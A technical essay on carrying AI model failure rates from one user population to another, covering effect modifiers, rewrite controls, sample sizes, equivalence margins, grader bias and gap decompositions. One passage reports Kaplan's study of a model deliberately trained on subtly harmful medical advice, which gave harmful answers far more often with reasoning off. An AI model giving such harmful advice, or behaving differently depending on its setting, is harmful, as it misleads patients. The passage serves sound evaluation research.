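If two types of request had different failure rates under the old model and the new model changes those rates, then the ratio of new to old rates, the absolute reduction, or both must differ between the types. With old rates $p$ and $q$ and a common ratio $r$, the reductions are $(1-r)p$ and $(1-r)q$. These are equal only if $p = q$ or if $r = 1$, in which case the new model has changed nothing. A claim that a new model "works equally well for everyone" is therefore incomplete without a stated measure.

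The ratio of 0.5 is the same in both populations, but to predict the new model's failure rate in the target, the developer must multiply it by the old model's rate there, 2.8%, which gives 1.4%. This is convenient when the target users already have the old model and someone has counted its failures. Otherwise the developer must first estimate the old model's rate in the target, which again requires accounting for every variable that predicts failure and is distributed differently in the two populations.

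Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, give the general formula for medical treatments. In the notation used here, with a ratio $\rho$ that may depend on a variable $V$,

$$R_T^{\text{new}} = \sum_v P_T(v)\, R_T^{\text{old}}(v)\, \rho(v)$$

The ratios come from the source population, and everything else comes from the target population. $V$ only needs to include the variables that both change the ratio and differ between the populations.

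When the ratio varies, applying the source's overall ratio to the target can give the wrong failure rate. Suppose the new model halves the rate of coding failures but leaves the rate of lookup failures unchanged. The overall ratio is then 0.75 in the source, where coding accounts for half of the old model's failures, and 0.57 in the target, where it accounts for six sevenths. Multiplying the old model's rate in the target by 0.75 gives 2.1%, but the new model's true rate there is 1.6%.

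The odds of failure are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, and logistic regression, a common method, reports its results as ratios of odds. Chandler and Ishak (2026), in *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem*, explain a further problem with these ratios, which is that the overall odds ratio can depend on the population even if the odds ratio is the same for every kind of case.

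For example, if two types of request fail 50% and 10% of the time, and the odds of failure are halved for each, the overall odds ratio is 0.56 when the types are equally common and 0.52 when nine requests in ten are the riskier type. At the failure rates in the worked example, the ratio stays within about 0.003 of 0.5. The problem matters mainly on difficult benchmarks, where models fail often.

### Choosing the measure by mechanism

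Evaluators need a reason to expect one measure to stay constant rather than another. Anders Huitfeldt, an epidemiologist, argues that the reason should come from how the treatment works. His blog post *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019) illustrates this with another version of the Russian roulette example. In an imaginary Russian trial, 1% of people who don't play die within a year, compared with 18% of those who play once. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5% of people die each year. The task is to predict how many Norwegians would die in a year if they all played once.

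Applying the Russian risk ratio of 18 to Norway gives a predicted risk of 9%, while applying the risk difference of 17 points gives 17.5%. Huitfeldt prefers the survival ratio, which is the chance of surviving with the game divided by the chance without it. This is about 5/6 and gives 17.1%. Five sixths is also the share of empty chambers in the revolver, which is a physical reason to expect the same ratio in Norway, whereas nothing about the gun corresponds to a risk ratio of 18.

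*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) develops this into a general rule, which the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed in 1958. Under this rule, researchers should use the risk ratio for treatments that lower a risk and the survival ratio for treatments that raise it.

To see why, let $\mu_0$ be the risk without treatment and $\mu_1$ the risk with it. Suppose that a drug causes an allergic reaction in everyone with a certain predisposition, that a share $b$ of people have it, and that it is unrelated to their other risks. A treated person avoids a reaction only by escaping both the ordinary causes and the drug:

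$$1 - \mu_1 = (1 - \mu_0)(1 - b)$$

The survival ratio is then $1 - b$, whatever the ordinary risk. If a treatment instead prevents the outcome in a share $d$ of the people who would otherwise have it, then $\mu_1 = \mu_0(1 - d)$ and the risk ratio is constant.

The choice can greatly change the prediction for an individual patient. In another example from Huitfeldt's post, a drug raises the yearly risk of an allergic reaction from 1% to 2% in a trial. A patient with a severe peanut allergy has a 10% risk without the drug. The risk ratio predicts a 20% risk with the drug, and the survival ratio predicts 10.9%. The second figure is much more plausible if the drug has nothing to do with peanuts.

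The same reasoning can apply to software. Suppose a developer adds a filter that wrongly blocks one reply in 100 at random. The source's failure rate rises from 1.6% to 2.58%, a ratio of about 1.6. Applying that ratio to the target's 2.8% gives 4.5%, but the correct answer is 3.8%, because 99% of the replies that would have succeeded still do.

Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on strong assumptions. The predisposition must be unrelated to the ordinary risk and equally common in both populations, and the treatment must never have the opposite effect on anyone, a condition statisticians call monotonicity. A random filter comes close to meeting these conditions, but a new model almost certainly does not, because it will fix some failures and introduce others.

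Developers can at least check how badly monotonicity fails by giving both models the same requests and counting the failures that disappear and those that appear. Each request needs several replies from each model, because a failure can appear or disappear by chance even when the risk hasn't changed.

### Cinelli and Pearl's reply

In the post, Huitfeldt also criticizes the selection diagrams of Pearl and Bareinboim. If a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease in men, Huitfeldt argues, researchers who use the diagrams can't apply this result to women unless they have measured every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes. With the diagrams, researchers carry over the outcomes with and without treatment separately, and don't use the information in how the two are related.

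Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply that the relationship belongs in the diagram. They move the roulette trial to Los Angeles, where 1% of people die without the game and 17.5% with it, and ask what percentage would die with it in New York, where 5% die without it. A diagram of only the game and death doesn't permit a prediction, because some unknown difference between the cities affects death. They add two causes of death, poor health and bad luck with the gun. Only health differs between the cities, luck is independent of health, and a player dies if either cause is present.

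In Los Angeles, the game kills (17.5 − 1)/99, or one sixth, of the people who would otherwise have survived. In New York, 5% die anyway and the game kills a sixth of the other 95%, for a total of 20.8%. Assuming a constant survival ratio gives the same answer, but here the constant ratio follows from the assumptions about causes.

Starting from the causes also shows what happens when an assumption fails. If the game could save some people who would otherwise have died, the survival ratio might differ between the two cities. Cinelli and Pearl show that New York's rate would still be between 16.8% and 20.8%, as long as the game's chances of killing and saving people were the same in both cities.

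A trial in another city can test that assumption. If Chicago's death rate were 25% with the game and 10% without it, the two trials together would imply that the game never saves anyone and kills one sixth of those who would have survived. If Chicago's rate without the game were 5% instead, the calculation would give a negative probability that the game saves someone, so the assumption would be wrong.

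Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A for children. They used results from Aceh, in Indonesia, to predict deaths in West Java, where about 46 in 1,000 children died without the supplement. Assuming that vitamin A never kills, they predicted about 33 deaths per 1,000 with it, and the actual figure was 32. Sheps's rule gives nearly the same prediction, because multiplying 46 by the Aceh risk ratio of 0.73 gives about 34. Subtracting the Aceh risk difference of about 3 deaths per 1,000 would have given 43.

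One successful prediction is limited evidence, especially as the Aceh trial leaves wide uncertainty around it. Cinelli and Pearl also warn against using their model where many children die of causes that vitamin A can't prevent.

Cinelli and Pearl have the stronger argument about method, since their diagram shows why a ratio should stay constant and when it won't. But Huitfeldt is right that knowing the mechanism can greatly shorten the list of things to measure. For example, it is much easier to find out how many chambers a revolver has than to identify every cause of death that differs between two countries.

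### What the evaluator chooses

Once an evaluator has fixed the model, the setting and the definition of failure, the failure rates and the shares of each kind of request in the two populations are matters of fact. How an update works is also a matter of fact, though it may not be known. For example, an update might prevent a constant share of failures or add new ones at random.

How the evaluator groups requests determines whether language is an effect modifier or part of the mix of requests, and the measure used to compare two models determines whether request type modifies an improvement. A report that calls language an effect modifier should therefore state which requests the evaluator treated as the same and, if it compares models, which measure it uses.

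Some ways of describing requests or comparing failures can still be bad choices. In case B, an evaluator who sorts requests only by type will underestimate the target's failure rate, whether or not they call language an effect modifier. Two evaluators who both record each request's language can reach the correct rate even if they disagree about whether language is a modifier.

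## Testing whether a variable changes the chance of failure

The hypothesis to test is that, among requests of one type, a variable makes no difference to how often the model fails. For a variable $V$, such as the user's dialect,

$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{type}, V) = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{type})$$

If this is false, $V$ is an effect modifier, and the evaluator may have to measure it.

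The evaluator should test each type of request separately, because a variable may matter for one type and not another. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles in English and Korean. On eight kinds of puzzle that work the same way in both languages, such as Sudoku, no model's accuracy differed between languages by more than 5 percentage points. On a code-breaking puzzle, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% in English and 5.7% in Korean. The Korean version is not an exact translation, since it requires the model to take written syllables apart and put them back together. But averaging over all the puzzles would have given a language gap that was wrong for both the code-breaking puzzle and the other eight kinds.

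### Four designs

Evaluators can test the hypothesis in four ways, which differ in what they hold fixed:

| Design | Held fixed | What a difference in failure rates can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change one feature of a request | The rest of the request | The feature itself changes the chance of failure |
| Give different users the same tasks | The task | Something about how these users pursue the task changes it |
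| Compare groups within request types in logs | The request type | The groups' failure rates differ, for whatever reason |
| Replay the same contexts in two settings | The conversation so far | The setting changes the chance of failure |

Changing one feature gives the clearest evidence of whether it affects failure, but only for the change the evaluator made. For example, OpenAI researchers swapped the user's first name while keeping the message the same. This test can't show whether people with those names write messages that fail more often.

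Evaluators can include those differences in writing by giving real people the same tasks, as in the customer service experiment with speakers of two American dialects. But they have to recruit enough people, and they may not learn which part of the writing mattered.

Comparing groups' failure rates within a request type, using logs of real requests, tests the hypothesis in the form required for reweighting. The comparison is easy to misread, though, because one group may send harder coding requests. Group membership is then an effect modifier among coding requests, and including it can improve the estimate, even if the model serves both groups equally well when they ask for the same thing.

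Replaying contexts under different settings tests the effect of the setting rather than the user. Kaplan (2026) gives an extreme example in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When he asked it new medical questions, it gave harmful answers to 2% of them with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. Kaplan damaged the model on purpose, so we can infer little about ordinary products from the size of the gap. Still, operators sometimes turn reasoning off to save money, and an evaluator who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed nearly all of the harm.

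### A paired test, step by step

To test whether writing coding requests in halting English makes a model fail more often, an evaluator could take a sample of requests in fluent English, rewrite each one as a learner might have written it, run the model on both versions and compare the failure rates.

That comparison mixes the effect of the learner's English with the effect of rewriting, because any rewrite may drop a detail or reorder the instructions. The evaluator therefore needs a control that rewords the request in fluent English, and should compare the learner's version with this control instead of the original.

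Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used such a control in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They used prompts from three benchmarks: CoQA, which asks questions about a passage; CosmosQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense; and DS-1000, which asks for data science code. A language model rewrote the prompts in the voices of 1,200 invented characters, based on 100 descriptions, each in 12 versions that added an age, a level of education, a native language, or a gender or sexual identity. As a control, the model also rewrote every prompt in Standard American English. Comparing results on the original prompts and the standard rewrites shows the effect of rewriting alone, and comparing the standard rewrites with a character's shows the effect of that character's style.

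A control should leave the variable under test unchanged, but the standard rewrites used as the control on CoQA did not quite do so. They read at a US school grade of 11.9, compared with 8.8 for the original text and 8.1 for the rewrites of the lowest-scoring characters. Some of the score gap between those characters and the control may therefore reflect the control's unusually formal prose. Evaluators can easily catch this by measuring the reading grade of the control rewrites before running any model on them.

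**Checking the meaning.** If a rewrite loses information, the resulting failure can be mistaken for an effect of style, as may have happened with the questions in learners' English. Truong and colleagues had a language model check whether each rewritten passage still supported the correct answers. In one CoQA passage, a woman can say only "hello" in Chinese and decides to learn more words, beginning with "thank you". A model that had read the rewritten passage was asked for the first phrase she learns and answered "ni hao", meaning hello. The passage still contained the right answer, so this counted as the model's mistake, though perhaps an understandable one.

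Gemma-3-27B, the checker behind the main results, wrongly accepted 13% of a trial set of 77 deliberately altered answers. The researchers also kept a whole passage if at least 75% of its questions passed. They call their estimates a lower bound on the effect of style because the check discards doubtful rewrites, but this holds only if few bad rewrites get through. It helps that a stricter rule, which kept only the questions that passed, gave much the same results.

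Discarding rewrites can create a difference in failure rates even when style has no effect. Suppose half the requests are hard and fail 20% of the time, and the other half fail 2% of the time, so the overall rate is 11% in either style. If the check discards half of the hard requests in the learner's version, that version's rate falls to 8%, and poor English appears to reduce failures.

Gemma refused to rewrite 21% of the CosmosQA prompts and 10% of those in DS-1000, so the danger is real. Truong and colleagues sorted the original prompts into ten levels of difficulty, based on how well the ten models they tested did on them. They then averaged the remaining prompts' scores, weighting each level by its share of the original benchmark. This is ordinary reweighting, but by difficulty instead of request type. It works if the missing prompts at each level resemble the remaining ones. A simpler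 alternative is to compare only requests for which both rewrites are available, but the result applies only to requests of that kind.

The same request may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Truong and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows this variation but don't report repeated runs. An evaluator can find out how much of a difference is due to chance by running the control version twice and comparing the results. Kaplan did this for 40 configurations on one set of questions. Two of the 40 intervals for the difference excluded zero, the number expected from 95% intervals when nothing has changed.

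Repeated runs reduce only one source of noise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the number of requests needed for a paired comparison is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \; \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $K$ is the number of replies to each version. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much replies to the same request vary, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference varies from one request to another. (The two $z$ values set the error rates and add up to about 2.8 for the usual choices.) In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one reply to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. No number of replies could bring it below 6.6, because $\omega^2$ remains. Miller also advises against making the model less random just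 for the test, since this can change its behavior and even increase the noise.

**Counting requests instead of replies.** Replies to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide less evidence than replies to ten different requests. If the outcomes of replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, then 2,000 replies, ten to each of 200 requests, provide about as much evidence as 360 independent replies. Miller found that on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating questions as independent. Kaplan's questions each came in six paraphrases, so he calculated his intervals by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

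### What the rewritten benchmarks found

Truong and colleagues ranked the characters by score and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The average gap was 20 points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000. These are gaps between percentage changes relative to the standard rewrite, so the changes in accuracy are smaller. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell from 78% to 73% on CosmosQA and from 18% to 12% on DS-1000.

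Even those figures are probably too large, because the researchers chose the best and worst characters with the same data they used to measure the gap. On 1,000 coding questions with a pass rate of about 15%, the top and bottom quarters could differ by about 3 points by chance. The researchers could have avoided this by using half of the questions to choose the characters and the other half to measure the gap.

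Low scores that recur across models and benchmarks are better evidence that luck doesn't explain everything. Depending on the benchmark, between 7% and 20% of the characters scored in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models. Of the 1,200 characters, 14 did so on all three benchmarks, compared with the three or four at most that would be expected if the benchmarks were unrelated. Nine of those 14 had less than a high school education, an attribute given to only one character in 12.

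So these rewrites were harder for the models, though the reason is less certain. A model that imitates someone with little schooling may write more vaguely as well as less formally. All ten models read the same rewrites, so vague writing would also help explain why they tended to struggle with the same characters on CoQA, where scores had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. On CosmosQA the correlation was 0.07. Either each model had trouble with different styles there or most of the variation was noise, and a second run of the same models would have helped to tell which.

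### A baseline fixed at 100%

Choosing which requests to analyze can also produce a false effect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice questions that software had rewritten in six dialects of English by applying grammatical rules. For African American English, for example, the software turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying".

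One of their tables covers every question that the software altered. Another covers only the questions that the model had answered correctly in Standard American English, to show where a model can answer a question but fails when it is asked in dialect. The two tables can show very different results. For Gemma 2B on MMLU, switching to Singaporean English changed accuracy by 0.0 points in the first table and by −21.6 points in the second.

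The published percentages are enough to reconstruct what happened, give or take a few questions:

| Gemma 2B on MMLU | Right in Singaporean English | Wrong in Singaporean English | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right in Standard American English | 3,102 | 855 | 3,957 |
| Wrong in Standard American English | 858 | 6,797 | 7,655 |
| Total | 3,960 | 7,652 | 11,612 |

The restricted table includes only the top row, so its baseline is 100% and accuracy can only fall. It counts the 855 answers that went from right to wrong but omits the 858 that went from wrong to right. Restricting the data to questions answered correctly in Singaporean English would make the standard version look worse by nearly the same amount.

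Gemma 2B got about a third of these four-option questions right, and guessing would get a quarter. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky, and almost any rewording could have changed which questions it got right. The study had no control rewrite to measure how often a change of wording unrelated to dialect alters the answer.

GPT-4o-mini gives a different result. On the same questions, about 930 answers went from right to wrong and about 604 from wrong to right, a net loss of 2.8 points. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the pairs that changed and calculates the probability of an imbalance at least this large if both directions were equally likely. Here that probability is close to zero. The rewriting did hurt GPT-4o-mini, but the loss was a quarter of the 11.2 points in the restricted table.

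The table of all altered questions has a separate problem, because it compares scores on different sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score falls from 71.5% in Standard American English to 65.4% in Chicano English, a loss of 6.1 points. However, the software altered only 6,772 questions for Chicano English, and they were harder than average. On those same questions, the model scored 66.5% in Standard American English, according to counts in the study's appendix. Dialect therefore accounts for about 1.1 points of the loss, and the difference in questions accounts for the other 5.

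### How many requests a test needs

Before running a test, the evaluator should work out whether it could detect a difference worth knowing about. The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting the difference, called the power of the test. For two separate groups with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of requests needed in each is about

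$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where 7.85 is the square of the 2.8 mentioned earlier.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Design | Requests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 2% | Separate groups | About 2,300 per group |
| 1% and 2% | Pairs, with most failures shared | About 940 pairs |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | Separate groups | About 235,000 per group |

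The rates double in every row, but detecting the doubling takes about a hundred times as many requests when failures are rare. With 2,300 requests per group, an evaluator would expect to see none of the rarer failures in most tests.

The figure for pairs assumes that 1.1% of requests fail only after the change and 0.1% fail only before it. Another 0.9% then fail both times, and pairing removes the noise from those requests. If a request that failed before the change were no more likely than others to fail after it, the test would need about 2,300 pairs, and pairing would not reduce the number of runs. The evaluator can use a small pilot to estimate the share of requests that fail both times.

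Pairing also requires a record of which replies belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared a model's performance under different conditions on 5,000 problems but did not link the results for the same problem across conditions, so it had to compare the averages of three runs.

### Ruling out an important difference

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. With 1,000 requests per group, an evaluator would miss a real doubling from 1% to 2% more than half the time. If both groups had ten failures in 1,000 requests, the estimated difference would be zero, but the 95% interval would run from about −0.9 to +0.9 percentage points, so one group's failure rate could still be almost twice the other's.

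An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, in one direction or the other, and looks for evidence against both possibilities. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each side gets its own test at the 5% level.)

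The margin should depend on the decision the evaluator is making. If the non-English share of each request type might rise by 40 percentage points, and the evaluator can tolerate an error of 0.2 points in the overall failure rate, the gap in failure rates between English and non-English requests must be under 0.5 points (0.2 divided by 0.4).

Showing this around a failure rate of 1% takes about 6,800 requests per group for 80% power if the true difference is zero, three times as many as detecting a doubling. If the true difference is 0.2 points, it takes about 15,000 per group, because the estimate will tend to fall closer to the margin. Pairing can reduce these numbers. If half of the failures occur in both versions of a request and the true difference is zero, about 3,400 pairs are enough.

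Two conditions can pass an equivalence test even when their failure rates really differ. Choi and colleagues set a margin of 10 points for their puzzles, and accuracy in English and Korean was equivalent within that margin on the eight matched kinds of puzzle. On three of these kinds, McNemar tests also found differences for four models, none larger than 4.8 points, though the tests weren't corrected for the number of models. Choi and colleagues note that equivalence within their margin doesn't mean equal accuracy. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles that models often get wrong, but it would be useless for a chatbot that fails 1% of the time.

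Readers may also disagree with the margin the evaluator chose. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this disagreement by reporting the tightest margin the data would support. With ten failures in 1,000 in each group, that margin is about 0.7 percentage points. A reader who needs to rule out a difference of 0.5 points can then see that the study was too small.

### When the grader creates the difference

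All of these calculations assume that the failure count is correct. In large tests, software or another language model usually grades the outputs, and it may make more mistakes with one group than with another.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in both English and Spanish. The grader catches every failure, but it also flags 1% of good English replies and 2% of good Spanish ones. The observed failure rates are then

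$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 1.99\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 2.98\%$$

Language looks like a modifier although it has no effect on the model. A larger sample makes this problem worse because it estimates the wrong difference more precisely. With 10,000 replies in each language, the difference would almost certainly be statistically significant.

Grader errors can also hide a real modifier. If the true failure rates were 1% in English and 2% in Spanish, and the grader's false-positive rates were 2% in English and 1% in Spanish, both observed rates would be 2.98%. With a large enough sample, the data would pass an equivalence test even though failures were twice as common in Spanish.

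Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a false effect of this kind when they tested whether wording changes accuracy. They gave models the same questions in 12 differently worded templates. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates under a rigid scoring method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. The standard deviation was only 0.005 when another language model judged the written answers, so nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring method.

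Wording can change individual results even when the average is stable. People also graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 hard science questions from another benchmark, and all 12 templates got the same verdict on only 52% of the questions. As with Gemma 2B and Singaporean English, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. A stable average is enough for carrying over an average failure rate, but a person can still get a wrong answer because of how they worded the question.

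Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when they are the same on both sides of a comparison. This is nearly true for differences in failure rates. If a judge catches a share $s$ of failures and flags a share $f$ of good replies in both groups, the observed difference is $(s - f)$ times the true one. A judge that catches every failure and flags 1% of good replies would therefore report a true difference of 1 percentage point as 0.99 points. The ratio is distorted more. With the same judge, true rates of 1% and 2% appear as 1.99% and 2.98%, so a doubling looks like an increase of about 50%.

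Equal bias is a reasonable assumption when the same judge grades replies to the same questions before and after an update. It is much less safe when one group's conversations are in Spanish or in English that is hard to follow. Kaplan's grader agreed with reviewers on most replies but had trouble with replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. A group whose messages are harder to understand might get more of these replies.

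The evaluator can fix this by having people who can read both groups' conversations check the grader separately for each group. If the grader catches every failure, they only need to check the replies it flagged. With 10,000 replies per language in the first example, they would check 199 English and 298 Spanish replies and find about 100 real failures in each language. But the evaluator can't know that the grader catches every failure unless people also read a random sample of the replies it passed.

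### Sorting the variables

The evaluator can combine these steps into a procedure for each variable and request type:

1. Before seeing results, choose the margin and work out how many requests the test needs.
2. Run the test with a control and a meaning check if it uses rewrites, and with each reply linked to its request.
3. Have people check the grader in every group, and correct the failure counts if its error rates differ.
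4. Calculate the 95% and 90% intervals for the difference in failure rates, with requests as the independent units.
5. If the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin, classify the variable as having no important effect, even if the difference is statistically significant. Otherwise, classify it as a modifier if the 95% interval excludes zero, and as undetermined if it does not.

A variable can count as a modifier under the last rule even if part of its interval lies inside the margin. This favors measuring the variable when its effect is uncertain, and the only downside is usually some loss of precision.

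The dialect study has enough data to try out the sorting rule with a margin of 0.5 points. The intervals below follow from the counts that Pan and colleagues published, and treat the questions as independent:

| Model, questions and dialect | Change in failure rate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU, Singaporean | +2.8 points | 2.1 to 3.5 | 2.3 to 3.4 | Modifier |
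| Mistral 7B, SciQ, Chicano | +0.2 points | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.4 | No important effect |
| Gemma 2B, MMLU, Singaporean | 0.0 points | −0.7 to 0.7 | −0.6 to 0.6 | Undetermined |

The first result is provisional because, without a control rewrite, some of the 2.8 points could come from rewording in general. Gemma 2B's estimate is closer to zero than Mistral's, but only Mistral's is precise enough to rule out a difference of half a point. With a margin of 1 point, Gemma 2B's result would be classified as "no important effect", so researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results.

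An evaluator who tests many variables at the 5% level should also expect some false modifiers, about one for every 20 variables that have no effect on the chance of failure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for this by counting every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report.

"Undetermined" is a legitimate result, and small tests will often produce it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested for equivalence within 2 points on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, but not on a separate 77-question exam, which was too short for this. When failures are rare, the test needs far more data. If a model fails once in 10,000 replies, ruling out a difference of half that rate takes about 685,000 requests per group. The effects of most variables will then remain undetermined unless the evaluator can compare paired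 requests or deliberately sample the requests most likely to fail.

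## Splitting an observed gap in failure rates, and allowing for what was not measured

A test can show that a variable changes the chance of failure, but not how much of a particular gap the variable accounts for. Once an evaluator has counted failures in both populations, they can divide the gap into a part due to the request mix and a part due to a change in conditional failure probability.

Demographers have split differences between two rates into components since at least 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for doing so. Economists use a related calculation, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study income differences between groups. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that explaining a difference in a model's accuracy is a similar problem.

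### Two orders, two answers

In case B, where language affects failure, the rate rises by 2.44 points, from 1.76% in the source to 4.2% in the target. Suppose the evaluator has recorded only the type of each request:

| | Source share | Target share | Source failure rate | Target failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 20% | 60% | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Factual lookup | 80% | 40% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

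The split depends on whether the evaluator changes the mix or the failure rates first when moving from the source rate to the target rate. Changing the mix first gives an intermediate rate of 3.08% and the split shown earlier, with 1.32 points due to the mix and 1.12 to the change in failure rates. Changing the failure rates first gives an intermediate rate of 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1.5%, or 2.4%, with 0.64 points due to the change in failure rates and 1.80 to the mix. The mix therefore accounts for 54% of the gap in the first order and 74% in the second.

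The order matters because the two failure rates rose by different amounts, 1.6 points for coding and 0.4 for lookups. The conditional part of the gap is an average of these two increases, so it depends on how much coding there is in the population used for averaging. If $c$ is the share of coding,

$$\text{conditional part} = 1.6c + 0.4(1 - c) = 0.4 + 1.2c$$

Weighting by the source's mix ($c = 0.2$) gives 0.64 points, and weighting by the target's ($c = 0.6$) gives 1.12. If both failure rates had risen by the same number of points, every mix would give the same answer. The 0.48-point difference is a joint effect of coding becoming both more common and riskier, so we can't use arithmetic to attribute it to just one of those changes.

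Averaging the two orders gives 1.56 points for the mix and 0.88 for the failure rates. This treats the two populations alike, but sometimes one order fits the question better. An evaluator who wants to know how well reweighting by type would have predicted the target's failure rate should change the mix first, because the remaining 1.12 points are the error in that prediction. Changing the failure rates first shows how much more often the source users' requests would fail at the target's rates.

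### Comparing populations on the cases they share

Cai and colleagues instead compare the failure rates on a third mix, built from cases that are common in both populations. The share of type $k$ in this shared mix is proportional to

$$\frac{P_S(k)\, P_T(k)}{P_S(k) + P_T(k)}$$

which is large only if both populations contain plenty of that type. In case B the shared mix is 36% coding and 64% lookups, and the gap splits into three steps:

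| Step | Failure rate before and after | Part of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source mix to shared mix, at the source's failure rates | 1.76% to 2.29% | 0.53 points (mix) |
| Source's failure rates to target's, on the shared mix | 2.29% to 3.12% | 0.83 points (conditional) |
| Shared mix to target mix, at the target's failure rates | 3.12% to 4.20% | 1.08 points (mix) |

Swapping the source and the target now changes only the signs, but the shared mix is still a convention. Cai and colleagues also consider a formula that uses the smaller of the two shares for each type, which would put the conditional part at 0.80 points. They found that their conclusions in practice were not very sensitive to this choice.

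Using a shared mix helps more when the target contains types of request that the source lacks. If a tenth of the target's requests were for tax advice and the source had none, changing the mix first would require the source's failure rate on tax advice, which doesn't exist. The shared mix gives tax advice no weight, so all the failures on tax advice enter at the third step. If the populations have nothing in common, there is no shared mix and the method doesn't apply.

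When there are many variables, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which population each case came from. They then weight each source case by the estimated probability that it came from the target, assuming equal numbers of cases from each population. In case B, a coding request gets a weight of 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.75, and a lookup gets 0.4/(0.8 + 0.4), or one third. This weighting raises the share of coding requests in the source from 20% to 36%. No weight can exceed 1, whereas in ordinary reweighting the weight on a type of request grows without limit as that type becomes rarer in the source.

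Separating the two mix steps can also help a developer choose a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. The third step accounted for 17.2 points of lost accuracy and the other two for almost nothing, so the developer would need data on older people. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, the first step accounted for 2.0 points and the third for 5.2. Reweighting the existing data and refitting the model then raised its accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.

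Most of the accuracy that the employment model lost in Maryland, compared with West Virginia, came instead from the conditional part, which was 6.3 points with a standard error of about 1. The two mix steps came to 0.8 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.7. Cai and colleagues knew the cause because they had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects whether they have a job. With education included, a model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time in Maryland, up from 61%.

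A large conditional part may therefore mean only that a variable is missing from the records, as language is here in case B.

### Looking for the variables and subgroups responsible

Feng and colleagues' method also tries to identify which variables account for each part of a gap. In one of their examples, a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days was right 70% of the time for patients in general and 53% of the time for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from a difference in the mix of patients, but nearly every recorded variable differed significantly between the groups, so comparing averages was not enough to show which variables mattered.

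To narrow the list, Feng and colleagues calculate how accuracy would have changed for each demographic group if only certain variables had changed. The better this matches the actual pattern of changes, the higher the score for that set of variables. Each variable's final score is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the sets it could join.

Two diagnoses stood out: drug-induced or toxic-related conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to the hospital's clinicians because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. But the scores depend on assumptions about which variables influence which others, so a high score suggests a possible cause but doesn't prove it.

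An average can also hide a group for whom a model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests called SHIFT to find such groups. The user first sets the smallest subgroup size and loss of accuracy that matter. SHIFT then searches part of the data for a subgroup that exceeds both limits, and uses the rest to test whether its loss is real. It runs separate tests for losses due to a change in the mix of cases and losses due to a conditional change. If either test finds a subgroup, further tests check whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the loss.

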